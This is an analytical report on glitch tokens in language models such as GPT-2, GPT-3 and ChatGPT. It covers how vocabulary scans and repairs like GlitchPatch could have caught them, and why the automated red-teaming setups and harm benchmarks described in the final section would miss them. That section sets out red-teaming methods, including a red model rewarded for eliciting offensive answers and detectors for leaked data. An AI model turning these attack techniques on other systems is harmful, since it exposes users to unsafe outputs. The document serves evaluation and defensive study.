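| GPT-3, June 2020 | GPT-2's vocabulary and embeddings | Hard to tell from a base model's ordinary randomness |
| Instruction-following GPT-3 models, 2021 and 2022 | The same, and GPT-J from 2021 | Plain to anyone who asked for a repetition |
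| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | The same | Plain, and already present in public models |

OpenAI built a new vocabulary for only one of the four models, GPT-2. A tokenizer scan before training could have kept the odd strings out of GPT-2 and every later model that reused its vocabulary. OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, so outsiders had the smallest version's weights about nine months before GPT-2 XL came out.

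A tester would have struggled to show that the flagged tokens caused failures in the smallest model, because it often failed on ordinary words too. GPT-2 XL copied almost every ordinary word but only half of the anomalous tokens, and a careful tester could have noticed that gap before the last stage of the release. The resulting list would probably have included " TheNitrome" but not " SolidGoldMagikarp".

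OpenAI probably had its best opportunity to catch glitch tokens before it trained GPT-3. It was reusing GPT-2's vocabulary with a new collection of text, and it could have counted how often each token occurred in that text. A token with a very low count would have been suspect regardless of its embedding after training, and OpenAI could still have changed the vocabulary.

The count for " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-3's training data is unknown. It was zero in OpenWebText, but GPT-3's collection is larger and may contain the token. No one outside OpenAI can say where the token ranks in GPT-3's embeddings, because they are unreleased. Neel Nanda believes these embeddings are untied, but he bases this on private correspondence.

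The closest evidence comes from GPT-J and Phi-2, which share GPT-3's vocabulary but not its training data. " SolidGoldMagikarp" fails in both, so a scan would probably have flagged it in GPT-3 too. But GPT-J had almost twice as many confirmed glitch tokens as Phi-2, so neither model's list can substitute for GPT-3's.

The fourth premise is doubtful for GPT-3 in 2020 because the original davinci model only continued text. Unless a reviewer had thought of a prompt with copied examples, they would have seen what Scherlis saw in 2021, a list of rare strings and a model that seemed to handle them.

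### The instruction-following models and ChatGPT

OpenAI offered davinci-instruct-beta in 2021 and made instruction-following models the default in its API in January 2022. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* calls these models "particularly deranged" in their response to glitch tokens.

*anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of instruct*, a post from the weeks after the discovery, measured how much more consistent the failure had become. Its author asked several models to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" and started their answers with "The word is" and an opening quotation mark. The table gives the probability that the next token was "dis", which led to "disperse", or "dist", which led to "distribute".

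| Model | Type | "dis" | "dist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | Base | 0.04% | 0.003% |
| code-davinci-002 | Base | 32.0% | 32.7% |
| text-davinci-002 | Instruction-following | 99.99% | Almost 0 |
| text-davinci-003 | Instruction-following | 0.15% | 99.8% |

With davinci, neither wrong answer was likely, and a tester who sampled a few outputs would have seen no pattern. In code-davinci-002, the base model for text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, the two wrong answers together accounted for almost two-thirds of the probability. Training it to follow instructions then made one of them nearly certain.

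The instruction-following models therefore seem to have inherited the fault from their base model. A developer could have scanned the base model once and used the resulting list of tokens for every model built on it. Land and Bartolo describe what may be a similar case at Mistral, a French AI company. A leaked early version suggests that the company's closed "medium" model derives from Llama 2 70B, and that model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2.

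However, the evidence that instruction-following models inherit these faults from their base models is incomplete. For davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-001, the post found no base model that gave an unusually high probability to the instruction-following model's most likely wrong token. Rumbelow and Watkins saw most of the strange behaviour in davinci-instruct-beta, so a scan of davinci might have missed some of its faults. OpenAI could have avoided this uncertainty by scanning and testing davinci-instruct-beta itself before offering it.

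The first four premises hold best for ChatGPT. OpenAI had offered text-davinci-002 since the first half of 2022, so for months anyone could have asked a public model to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" and received "disperse". Outsiders could also have found the token without luck, because GPT-J's weights had been public since 2021 and a scan of them ranks it near the top. People who followed these models were already sharing such strings as curiosities. In *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a Twitter thread posted three days before Rumbelow and Watkins's announcement, one participant chose SolidGoldMagikarp and noted that it had been a single token since GPT-2.

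A scan would hardly have delayed ChatGPT's release. Glitch-token failures were strange but rare in ordinary use, and OpenAI seems to have patched the product soon after the discovery. A scan in November 2022 would most likely have led to the same patch about ten weeks earlier.

### Repairs at each stage

*A New Class of Glitch Tokens* describes it as surprising that glitch tokens survive, because finding them and removing them from the tokenizer "takes little effort". This is true before training, but every later repair has to be compatible with a model that has already learned to use the vocabulary.

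| Stage | Repair | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Rebuild the tokenizer or drop the tokens | The new vocabulary can contain new glitch tokens |
| After training | Reset the token's embedding, or correct the model's internal activity | Can affect other tokens |
| In use | Filter the input | Blocks or alters legitimate text |
| In use | Split the token into well-trained pieces | Needs a tested list for each model |

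For GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI could have chosen the first repair and dropped the 133 "truly weird" tokens. The tokenizer would then have split those strings into shorter pieces, leaving room in the vocabulary for more useful entries. But a new tokenizer does not solve the problem unless someone checks it. OpenAI built a new one for GPT-4, and *AnomaLLMy* still reports 413 major and 65 minor anomalies in its vocabulary.

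OpenAI could have reset an embedding at all four releases, since it had the weights. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, by Tang, Qi and colleagues, introduced one such method, GlitchEdit, which mixes the faulty vector with those of one to ten normal neighbours. The method is poorly suited to a token like " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J, which is close to almost every other token, so its nearest neighbours give little information about what the string means. In GPT-2, which has tied embeddings, the new vector would also change how the model scores the token as an output, so the model might start to write the username where it doesn't belong.

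Other methods leave the embeddings unchanged and intervene deeper in the model. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) records the normal range of activity in the later layers and pushes activity caused by glitch tokens towards that range. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li) adds a small trained component that switches on for glitch tokens.

Developers could filter a model's input without changing the model. Land and Bartolo suggest using lists of under-trained tokens to clean the input of deployed models. But a filter that deleted " TheNitrome" would have removed the subject from a reasonable question about the game studio. Inserting a space inside the name instead would have avoided the token and probably produced a good answer, but doing the same to a password or a line of code would corrupt it. Users also ran GPT-2 on their own machines and could have left the filter out.

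### GlitchPatch and the splitting of bad tokens

Splitting avoids this problem because it changes the tokens but not the text. The same string can usually be encoded as several token sequences, one of which the tokenizer produces by default. Models also handle the others well. *Broken Tokens?* reports that instruction-following models kept up to 93.4% of their usual performance on 20 benchmarks when the text was split at random, and 90.8% when it was split into single characters.

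The simplest way to split a token is to delete the merge that creates it. Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in their October 2026 paper on GlitchPatch, deleting the last merge of all 22,026 tokens that had failed their repetition, spelling or length test. This fixed 37% of those tokens but broke almost 10% of the tokens that had worked. Because far more tokens had worked than failed, the share of the vocabulary that failed rose from 17.2% to 18.9%.

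Deleting glitch tokens can break longer tokens that contain them. In Qwen3.8 27B, a model from Alibaba, "rastructure" is a glitch token and "Infrastructure" is a normal one. Deleting the merge that creates "rastructure" also stops the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure", so the model receives that word in three pieces and fails on it.

GlitchPatch leaves the merges in place. The tokenizer runs as usual, and a separate program then replaces the number of each known glitch token with the numbers of other tokens that spell the same string. To choose the replacement, Tang and colleagues list the ways to spell the string with tokens that passed all three tests. They rank these by how often the pieces, and neighbouring pairs of pieces, fail in short trials. The eight best candidates go through further tests. Each must pass three check prompts, and the ones that do receive a score based on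 twelve more:

*U* = *F*/12 − 2 · *R*/*P* − 0.02 · *A*/8

Here *P* is the number of the twelve prompts that the model passed with the original token. *F* is the number of previously failed prompts that it now passes, *R* is the number of previously passed prompts that it now fails, and *A* is the number of tokens added. The best candidate must score above 0.05 and then pass four final prompts.

Suppose a model passes six of the twelve prompts with the original token, and splitting the token into three pieces fixes five of the other six. If the split breaks none of the six that worked, the score is 5/12 − 0.005 ≈ 0.41, and the split can go forward. If it breaks two of them, the score falls to 5/12 − 2 · 2/6 − 0.005 ≈ −0.26, and the program rejects it.

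Tang and colleagues ran GlitchPatch and three rival methods on ten models. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the deletion of merges for comparison:

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed (of 22,026) | Normal tokens broken (of 106,230) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the last merge | Tokenizer | About 8,100 | About 10,300 |
| GlitchProber | Internal activity | 4,689 | 32 |
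| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 13,031 | 11 |
| GlitchCleaner | Added component | 14,993 | 53 |
| GlitchPatch | Token numbers in the input | 18,722 | 0 |

This model's fix rate of 85% is also the average over all ten. The last column is zero by design, as it would be for any model, because the model receives exactly the same numbers as before when a prompt contains no listed glitch token.

The comparison with the other methods is less reliable because Tang and colleagues ran those methods themselves. Zhang and colleagues had reported an average repair rate of 50% for GlitchProber on five models, while Tang and colleagues measured 25% on ten models. The broader definition of a glitch token doesn't explain the difference, since GlitchProber's rate stays at about 23% when only repetition failures count. Most of the difference must come from the choice of models or the details of the setup.

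The gains are also smaller outside the three kinds of test used to choose the replacements. On five models, Tang and colleagues tried 2,000 glitch tokens each in questions about a named thing, in sentences to copy exactly and in code. The repair raised average accuracy from 45% to 68%. On four standard benchmarks, it altered the input of 489 questions across the ten models but changed whether the answer was right in only seven of those questions.

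A rule table works only for the model it was built for. Building one took between about 20 minutes and two hours on eight A100 processors, which is little computing time for a company about to release a model. But the developer must already have a list of glitch tokens, so GlitchPatch can use a scan's results but can't replace the scan. It also acts only on the input, so it doesn't help if a model wrongly writes a glitch token that wasn't there.

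For GPT-2 and GPT-3, the largest uncertainty is whether the method works on the kind of token found in 2023. Tang and colleagues tested neither model and do not report separate results for severely under-trained tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 3,304 tokens stayed broken, which could include all 556 that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B. The scoring rule also excludes the worst cases. If the model fails all twelve prompts with the original token, *P* is zero, the score is undefined, and the program leaves the token unchanged. This happened to only about 0.1% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8 27B, probably because a few of the prompts are multiple choice and a model can guess the right answer.

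Older evidence suggests that splitting would have worked on " SolidGoldMagikarp". It isn't part of any longer token, so OpenAI could have deleted its last merge without harming any other token. That would most likely have left " Solid" and "GoldMagikarp". The second is also a glitch token, so OpenAI would have had to split that too, at least once. After that, the string would have resembled the nonsense strings that GPT-2 XL and GPT-J copied almost every time in Rumbelow and Watkins's test.

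## Why the scans were not run, and what developers did afterwards

OpenAI does not appear to have publicly explained why glitch tokens stayed in its models for so long, or said whether anyone at the company had looked for them. It did not respond to a request for comment in February 2023, according to Vice's *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words*. On 9 February, Felton (2023) reported Rumbelow and Watkins's explanation in *Entering These "Unspeakable" Words Makes ChatGPT Act Strangely, Researchers Find*.

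OpenAI does explain some faults. When ChatGPT began to write nonsense in February 2024, the company published a short account of the cause (OpenAI, 2024). A software change had introduced a bug in the model's arithmetic on certain hardware, so the model picked slightly wrong tokens. The bug was unrelated to under-trained tokens, but it spoiled answers to ordinary questions, which glitch tokens rarely do.

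Any explanation of why OpenAI ran no scan, if it ran none, is a hypothesis. At least five reasons are plausible, and each leads to a different expectation about models designed after the fault became public in February 2023.

| Possible reason | What to expect of later models if this was the main one |
|---|---|
| Nobody knew about the fault or how to look for it | Few under-trained tokens in new vocabularies |
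| Developers reused the tokenizer and nobody was responsible for it | Many in inherited vocabularies, few in new ones |
| Average scores cannot show the fault | Many in both, until developers add a separate check |
| Outsiders lacked the weights | Fewer in models with public weights |
| The fault seemed too small to matter | Developers make cheap repairs and leave the tokens in place |

### What people knew, and who was responsible

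Ignorance is a good explanation for why the scans were not run on GPT-2 in 2019, because the academic work that Land and Bartolo draw on came later. In 2020, Bostrom and Durrett described the junk tokens that BPE leaves behind, and other researchers proposed BPE-dropout, which randomly skips some merges during training so that the model also sees the shorter pieces. In 2021, Biś, Podkorytov and Liu published a paper on how training shifts embeddings in a common direction.

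Ignorance is a less convincing explanation by the end of 2022, although a developer could have read all three papers without suspecting that a chatbot would answer "distribute" when asked to repeat a username. Some users already knew about this failure. In *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?*, the Twitter thread from three days before the announcement, one participant suggested getting GPT-3 to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a "fun exercise". Another had been using the models' different wrong answers to work out which instruction-following model came from which base model. In the thread, they treated the failure as a curiosity rather than a defect.

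One plausible reason the scans were not run for GPT-3 is that OpenAI reused GPT-2's tokenizer, a choice that surprised Neel Nanda. The vocabulary already worked, so the team training GPT-3 may have had no reason to revisit it.

In *TokEval*, which introduces a set of tests for tokenizers, Meister (2026) writes that developers usually choose a tokenizer by rules of thumb, such as vocabulary size, compression and an informal look at how it splits text. They rarely revisit the choice, partly because trying another tokenizer means reconfiguring everything from text processing to output.

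Even people who study tokenizers can miss a basic defect. Meister trained a group of models on mathematics and code before noticing that one of the tokenizers lacked tokens for some bytes, even though listing the bytes a tokenizer covers takes almost no time.

### Why average scores hide the fault

During training, developers mainly watch the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a sample of text it has not seen. Suppose the sample has *N* tokens, the token *t* occurs *n*ₜ times in it, and the model's average loss on those occurrences is ℓₜ. The overall loss is

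*L* = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₜ ℓₜ, so a token with *n*ₜ = 0 adds 0 · ℓₜ = 0, however large ℓₜ would be

A token missing from the sample can't affect the predictions after it either, so the model could fail on it completely without changing the loss.

A token that is merely rare does add something, but far too little to notice. Suppose a glitch token turns up once in 10 million tokens and costs the model 20 extra bits each time, including the damage to the predictions that follow. At about four bytes per token, this raises the loss by

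20 / (10,000,000 × 4) = 0.0000005 bits per byte

When Meister retrained the same models, changing only the random seed, the loss varied with a standard deviation of 0.00109 bits per byte. That is about 2,000 times the increase that one glitch token would cause. Rumbelow and Watkins classed 133 tokens as "truly weird", and that many together would raise the loss by only a sixteenth of that standard deviation.

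For 29 tokenizers, Meister compared the loss of a model trained with each one against the tokenizer's vocabulary utilisation, the share of its entries that occur at least once in a given text. The rank correlation was 0.14 on the validation text and −0.07 on text in the 31 languages that the models had been trained on, and neither was distinguishable from zero. On text in 215 languages, most of them absent from training, the correlation was 0.61, meaning that models whose tokenizers had higher utilisation tended to make worse predictions.

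So a developer who picks the tokenizer with the lowest loss will not necessarily get a fully used vocabulary. The evidence is limited, because 29 tokenizers are too few to reveal a weak correlation. Low utilisation is also only a rough sign of under-training, since a token for a programming command may be well trained but never occur in a sample of ordinary prose.

### The GPT-4o vocabulary

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, too soon after the discovery of glitch tokens for it to have influenced the vocabulary. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is a better test of whether the discovery changed OpenAI's practice. OpenAI built a new vocabulary for it with about 200,000 entries, twice as many as GPT-4's, and had known about glitch tokens for about 15 months by the time of the release.

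Land and Bartolo posted their method on 8 May 2024, days before GPT-4o appeared, so OpenAI cannot have used the paper when it designed the vocabulary. They covered GPT-4o in a later version. They could not scan its embeddings because the weights are private, but they found under-trained tokens by analysing the public tokenizer. One of these, a single character, appears to make the model produce the end-of-text marker. Several others, such as " 天天中彩票APP" (roughly "win the lottery every day app"), seem to come from Chinese advertisements.

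These tokens probably entered the vocabulary much as the r/counting usernames did. Spam pages repeat a slogan many times, and BPE turns it into a token. If OpenAI then filtered the spam out of the model's training text, the model had few or no examples from which to learn the token. The filtering is a guess, since OpenAI has not released the tokenizer's training text or the model's.

Existing methods could have found the slogans. Someone who reads Chinese could have spotted them in the vocabulary. If the training text was filtered, counting tokens in the filtered text would also have exposed them.

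GPT-4o therefore weakens three of the explanations, because OpenAI knew about the fault, was not reusing an old vocabulary, and had the weights. The main reservation is that OpenAI has not said when it built the vocabulary. If it did so before February 2023, more than a year before the release, the fault was discovered too late to help.

Someone at OpenAI may also have read the list and decided that a few lottery slogans did no harm. The tokens' presence in the released vocabulary is evidence that no check led to their removal, but not that OpenAI never ran one.

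### Llama 3, Qwen1.5, Gemma and Command R

Four companies released models with public weights in early 2024, about a year after the discovery and shortly before Land and Bartolo's paper. As before, the number confirmed is how many of the most suspect 2% of tokens in each vocabulary failed the repeat test. GPT-2 XL is included for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Vocabulary | Entries | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
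|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | OpenAI | New for GPT-2 | 50,257 | 67 of 999 | 0.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | Meta | GPT-4's, extended | 128,256 | 556 of 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | GPT-4's, extended | 128,256 | 462 of 2,540 | 0.36% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | Alibaba | GPT-4's, extended | 151,646 | 2,450 of 2,966 | 1.62% |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | Alibaba | GPT-4's, extended | 151,646 | 2,047 of 2,968 | 1.35% |
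| Gemma 2B | Google | Google's own | 256,000 | 3,161 of 5,117 | 1.23% |
| Gemma 7B | Google | Google's own | 256,000 | 800 of 5,117 | 0.31% |
| Command R | Cohere | Cohere's own | 255,029 | 306 of 5,012 | 0.12% |
| Command R+ | Cohere | Cohere's own | 255,029 | 75 of 5,012 | 0.03% |

Most of these models have a larger share of confirmed tokens than GPT-2 XL. The true share for Qwen1.5 32B is probably higher than the confirmed share, because the test covered only the most suspect 2% of tokens and 83% of those failed. The counts are not perfectly comparable between companies, because only some tokenizers accept unused control tokens typed as plain text.

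Vocabulary reuse explains part of the pattern. Land and Bartolo found some of the highest counts of glitch tokens in models that used another developer's large vocabulary but were trained from scratch on different text. Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 both inherited " ForCanBeConverted" from GPT-4's vocabulary.

GPT-4's tokenizer also makes some tokens rare in almost any text, because it lets a token begin with a punctuation mark or a tab, where GPT-2's allowed only a space. For example, "$PostalCodesNL" is a single token, but only if the dollar sign comes directly before the name. After a space, the tokenizer splits the name differently. The name can therefore appear in a model's training text without the token ever appearing.

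However, the companies that adopted GPT-4's vocabulary added under-trained tokens of their own. Meta's 28,000 additions include "krvldkf" and "ЎыџNЎыџN". Alibaba added archaic Chinese characters and Korean characters that are valid in principle but never occur in normal text.

Vocabularies that developers built themselves were not reliably cleaner. Gemma's vocabulary includes " müſſen", the German word for "must" spelled with the long s of old printing, and translations of "stock photos" such as " stockbilder" and " stockfotos". Command R and Command R+ failed on "AddLanguageSpecificText", and Command R+ also failed on "ephritidae", a fragment of the scientific name of a fruit fly family.

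The number of failures also depends on the model. Gemma 2B has about four times as many confirmed tokens as Gemma 7B, and Command R about four times as many as Command R+, although each pair shares a vocabulary. A larger model does not always reduce the number by much, since Llama 3 70B has only 17% fewer than Llama 3 8B. Land and Bartolo advise checking small test models first, which would probably overestimate the problem in the final model, but this is safer than underestimating it.

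Public weights let outsiders find the tokens in these models after release, but did not keep the tokens out. Outsiders could also discover some tokens in models with private weights. When Land and Bartolo asked Mistral's closed "large" model to repeat strings, it sometimes answered with control tokens, including one for calling tools. Mistral later released a tokenizer that contained these control tokens.

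Land and Bartolo both worked at Cohere, the developer of Command R. The 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens suggest that the company did not scan its vocabulary before release, despite the low counts for its models, because an encode-decode check would have found those tokens.

### The repairs that followed

Developers responded to some of the findings. Google fixed the problem with Gemma's HTML tags. Yi's tokenizer had a similar problem, and its developer, 01.AI, advised people not to use the "fast" version. Disabling the "slow" version of StableLM2's tokenizer removed the configuration error, and the program behind Cohere's odd flag characters now includes Land and Bartolo's correction.

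All these repairs changed configuration or text-processing code. None removed an under-trained token from a released model's vocabulary, which would have taken much more work.

The repairs are also some of the best available evidence about which checks developers had skipped. If Google had already found the split HTML tags and judged them harmless, an outside report would have given it little reason to change anything. More likely, nobody there had run the encode-decode check on the released tokenizer, or nobody had read the result. There is no such evidence for the under-trained tokens, because a company would leave them in place whether it had never looked for them or had found them and decided that retraining was not worth the cost.

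Changing a model's vocabulary after training may take less retraining than it seems. *MUTANT* (Rana, Menezes and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company Krutrim on tokenizers for Indian languages, describes replacing the vocabulary of Llama 3.2 1B after Meta had trained it. Tokens in both vocabularies kept their old vectors, and each new token started with the average of the vectors of the tokens the old tokenizer would have split it into. The researchers then trained only the embeddings and the output layer on another 40 billion tokens. The average score stayed at 0.34 on English benchmarks and fell from 0.58 to 0.57 on Indian-language benchmarks. They tried this only on a small model, so the result may not hold for one the size of GPT-3.

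Two of the five explanations fit the later models well: average scores do not reveal the fault, and it seems too small to matter. They are hard to separate, because a developer who judges a fault by its effect on average scores will consider one with no effect unimportant. OpenAI's behaviour suggests that public attention prompted it to act. It seems to have patched ChatGPT within days once people were sharing the strange answers, but it then released a new vocabulary that contained lottery slogans.

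Ignorance of the fault and reuse of existing vocabularies may still have been causes in 2019 and 2020, but removing them would probably not have been enough, since similar tokens kept appearing after the fault was widely known and in vocabularies that developers had built from scratch.

### Checks in tokenizer papers since 2025

Besides the encode-decode check and scans of small test models, Land and Bartolo recommended that developers process text the same way when training the tokenizer, training the model and serving users, and that they train the tokenizer on text similar to the model's training data.

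It is unclear how many companies now run such checks. A model report that doesn't mention one is weak evidence that the company skipped it, because reports leave out a lot of routine work. Papers about tokenizers are more informative, and three of them describe quite different checks.

Rana and colleagues come closest to the full embedding scan. They wanted to know whether including common phrases such as "in the morning" as single tokens makes better use of a vocabulary. They built two tokenizers of similar size from the same text. The tokenizers shared the first 90% of their vocabulary. For the last 10%, one continued with ordinary BPE and the other could merge across word boundaries. They then trained a model of about a billion parameters with each tokenizer.

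Both models had tied embeddings, so the scan needed unused reference tokens. Rana and colleagues added dummy tokens before training and kept them out of the training text, rather than picking reference tokens by hand from a finished vocabulary. They then looked for the real tokens closest to the dummies' average vector. This is easy for a developer, but not for an outsider who receives a finished model.

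Rana and colleagues report far fewer suspected glitch tokens with the phrases than with ordinary BPE. The cause is probably in the last 10% of the vocabulary, since the rest was the same. By that stage ordinary BPE has used up the frequent pairs within words and is merging rare strings, while many common phrases are still available. However, closeness to the dummies only flags a token as suspect, so fewer flags don't necessarily mean fewer failures. Rana and colleagues present the result as a sign that the vocabulary wastes less space, which gives developers a reason to run the scan even if they aren't worried about strange answers.

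TokEval covers the checks that need no trained model. Its 16 automatic tests include checks that the tokenizer covers every byte, that text survives encoding and decoding, and that every token is reachable. It combines the results into an overall pass, warning or failure. Meister ran the paper's experiments as part of tokenizer development for Apertus 2, a model backed by the Swiss AI Initiative, and thanks Sander Land for improvements to the software.

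The reachability test would not catch " SolidGoldMagikarp". That leaves vocabulary utilisation as the most promising measure, but a single percentage can hide a small number of bad tokens. Nanda counted 99 GPT-2 tokens that never occur in OpenWebText. The utilisation of GPT-2's vocabulary on that text would be

(50,257 − 99) / 50,257 ≈ 99.8%

Most developers would be pleased with this utilisation figure. " petertodd" would also count as used, since it occurs 29 times. To find the glitch tokens, a developer would have to list the unused and rarest entries and read them. Utilisation can expose a mismatch between the tokenizer and the model only if the developer measures it on the model's training text.

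TokEval does not examine embeddings, though they could help explain one of Meister's results. A tokenizer designed to treat languages more equally gave a worse loss than most comparable tokenizers. Meister suggests, but has not tested, that this tokenizer reserved many tokens for languages that were rare in the model's training text, so those tokens' vectors received few updates. An embedding scan of the trained model could test this explanation directly.

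The third paper, *Separate Before You Compress* (Darshana, 2026), uses the term "glitch token" differently. Darshana built a tokenizer for Sinhala and Hindi that never splits a syllable, and a test on 1.5 million sentences found no glitch tokens. In this test, the term seems to mean a malformed fragment, such as a joining mark with no letter attached. The test checked how the tokens are built and involved no language model, so it doesn't show whether a model would learn them.

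In the same test, 1,394 of the 128,001 new tokens, about 1%, never occurred. A count-based scan would flag exactly these tokens. Some may only be rare, because the test text was 5% of the collection. A token that occurred 20 times in the other 95% would have about a one in three chance of being absent from the test. The test also could not detect the kind of mismatch that probably produced " SolidGoldMagikarp", because its text came from the same collection as the tokenizer's training text.

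The test also covered only the new tokens. For English and everything else outside the two scripts, Darshana adopted all 200,019 entries of OpenAI's GPT-4o vocabulary, including the Chinese lottery slogans.

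## Whether a harm-focused red team would look for such tokens

Developers also red-team finished models, searching for inputs that make them misbehave. In harm-focused red-teaming, testers define harmful output in advance and look for inputs that produce it. Such a team could have found glitch tokens without anyone scanning the vocabulary or the weights, but only if it had tried one of the strings and counted the answer as a failure.

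### An early automated red team

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early automated system. One language model, the red model, writes a test question *x*, and the target model gives an answer *y*. A classifier then computes *r*(*x*, *y*), its estimate of the probability that the answer is harmful.

The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and Gopher was also the red model. The researchers gave the red model the heading "List of questions to ask someone:", let it continue, and kept the text up to the first question mark. The chatbot answered half a million different questions, and the classifier rated 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive.

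They then used reinforcement learning to reward the red model for questions that drew offensive answers. In the most aggressive version, the share of questions that drew such answers rose above 40%, but 78% of all the questions contained the word "invisible". Asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked so well that the red model produced few other questions.

The researchers needed a new detector for each new kind of harm. To find leaked training data, a program flagged any answer that shared 13 consecutive words with the training text, which turned up 1,709 answers. Another program searched for phone numbers in the answers to 100,000 questions that asked for one, and found them in 3,206. Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023), in *No Offense Taken*, built a similar pipeline from smaller public models and again searched for offensive replies.

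Newer tools let testers describe in ordinary language what they want to find. With Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher writes a short instruction about what to explore. One model then acts out the scenario with the target model over several turns, and another scores the conversation for traits such as deception. Bloom, released that December, takes a description of one behaviour and generates situations in which it might appear. A researcher could use either tool to look for problems with unusual strings, but would first have to think of testing for them.

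Benchmarks leave less room for this because they fix the prompts as well as the harms. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. It uses prompts designed to draw dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers from a chatbot, and a group of fine-tuned language models judges whether each answer violates the standard.

### Trying the string

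Perez and colleagues wanted questions in well-formed natural language because they were looking for failures that users might encounter. This requirement alone doesn't rule out glitch tokens, since "Who is SolidGoldMagikarp?" is well formed and contains the question mark that their program checked for.

The larger obstacle is how a language model chooses its words. Because training pushes down the scores of absent tokens, a red model with the same vocabulary and similar training data will avoid the very tokens that its target cannot handle. Suppose GPT-3 were red-teaming itself and gave " SolidGoldMagikarp" a probability of one in a billion at every position. Half a million questions of 12 tokens each have 6 million positions, so the expected number of appearances is

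6,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 0.006

Even this is too optimistic, because Perez and colleagues had the red model sample only from the most probable tokens at each position, those that together made up 95% of the probability. It could not have produced a token as improbable as this one.

The red model could still write the name in smaller pieces. It passes its question to the target as text, and the target's tokenizer splits that text again. If the red model writes " Solid", "Gold" and the rest in fragments, the target receives the single token " SolidGoldMagikarp".

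But a model with GPT-2's vocabulary is unlikely to put those pieces together. The tokenizer turned every occurrence of the name in its training text into one token, so the model was never trained on the pieces in that order. A red model with a different tokenizer is more likely to produce the sequence, since it may have been trained on the name as a series of ordinary tokens and learned to spell it. Using a model to test itself, as Perez and colleagues did with Gopher, is therefore a poor way to find this fault, although it worked well for finding offensive answers.

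Even if a red model could spell the names, something would have to lead it to write them. A question about Bitcoin developers might mention Peter Todd, but it would write his name as two capitalised words, which do not produce the token " petertodd". Testers could steer the red model with a heading such as "List of Reddit usernames", much as Perez and colleagues steered theirs towards phone numbers. But anyone who thought of that heading would already suspect usernames and could check the whole vocabulary with a short program instead.

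Human testers are unlikely to do much better. Perez and colleagues compared their results with 2,598 opening questions that paid workers had written to provoke a chatbot. If each question had contained a different, randomly chosen token from GPT-2's vocabulary, the questions would have covered about 5% of the vocabulary, but the workers had no reason to choose tokens at random. About 36% of their questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those Gopher wrote before any further training.

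The prompts in the MLCommons benchmark are just as unrelated to the tokenizer's vocabulary. According to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), the benchmark mainly measures how a system responds to malicious or vulnerable users. People who ask about a Reddit username or a small game studio usually don't fit either description.

Land and Bartolo note in their discussion of Llama 2 that adversarial searches not restricted to natural language have found some of these tokens by accident. A search with that restriction can find no failures without providing any evidence about these tokens. Perez and colleagues make the same point when they treat such a result as evidence only about the kinds of question the search has tried.

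### Counting the answer as a failure

Even if a red team tries a glitch token, by luck or because someone suggests it, the model's output has to fit the team's definition of harm to count as a finding.

Ghosh and colleagues list 12 hazard categories in the MLCommons taxonomy. Three cover violent, nonviolent and sex-related crimes. The others cover hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, sexual content, the sexual exploitation of children, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons such as chemical or nuclear ones, and specialised advice on subjects such as health and law. The table applies these categories, and the offensiveness classifier from 2022, to outputs like those of the GPT-3 models. The last two rows are hypothetical. All the entries are inferences from the definitions, not results from running either system.

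| Output | MLCommons hazard | Offensiveness classifier |
|---|---|---|
| "distribute" as the repetition of " SolidGoldMagikarp" | None | Not flagged |
| "You are not authorized to access this information." | None | Not flagged |
| "You're a fucking idiot" | Probably none | Flagged |
| Hostile description of " petertodd" with no factual claim | Probably none | Probably flagged |
| False accusation of fraud against " gmaxwell" | Defamation | Uncertain |

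Neither measure detects the most famous glitch, the reply "distribute", because the word itself is harmless. It is wrong only as an answer to a particular request, and neither measure checks whether the model did what the user asked.

The false refusal is even less likely to attract attention. A refusal is a good answer to most of the benchmark's prompts, so a model that refused to repeat a harmless username would look cautious. An evaluator could recognize the mistake only by considering whether the request was harmless.

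Whether the insult counts as harmful depends on the taxonomy. Akka's *Hazard reference*, a software company's guide to the MLCommons categories, describes hate as content that attacks people for a protected characteristic, which calling a user an idiot doesn't do. But Ai2's *26 Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models* includes a typology that lists insults under hate and harassment. The 2022 classifier would almost certainly have flagged the insult too, since it rated 82% of the chatbot's replies containing "an idiot" as offensive.

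A flagged insult would not necessarily have led anyone to the token. To explain 18,444 offensive answers, Perez and colleagues sorted the questions into 100 clusters and listed the noun phrases that most often accompanied offensive answers. A single odd question would have been easy to miss among the roughly 180 others in its cluster. The researchers advise testers to look at small groups of failures as well as large ones, but one of their proposed fixes is to block phrases such as "idiot", which would have hidden the insult without fixing the token.

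Hostile text about a real person is the harder case. *Glitch Tokens*, LessWrong's index page on the subject, lists three posts about " petertodd", so people noticed how GPT-3 treated the name. Akka describes defamation as false statements that harm the reputation of a person or organisation. A false accusation of fraud fits that description better than a vague description of " petertodd" as evil, which makes no clear factual claim.

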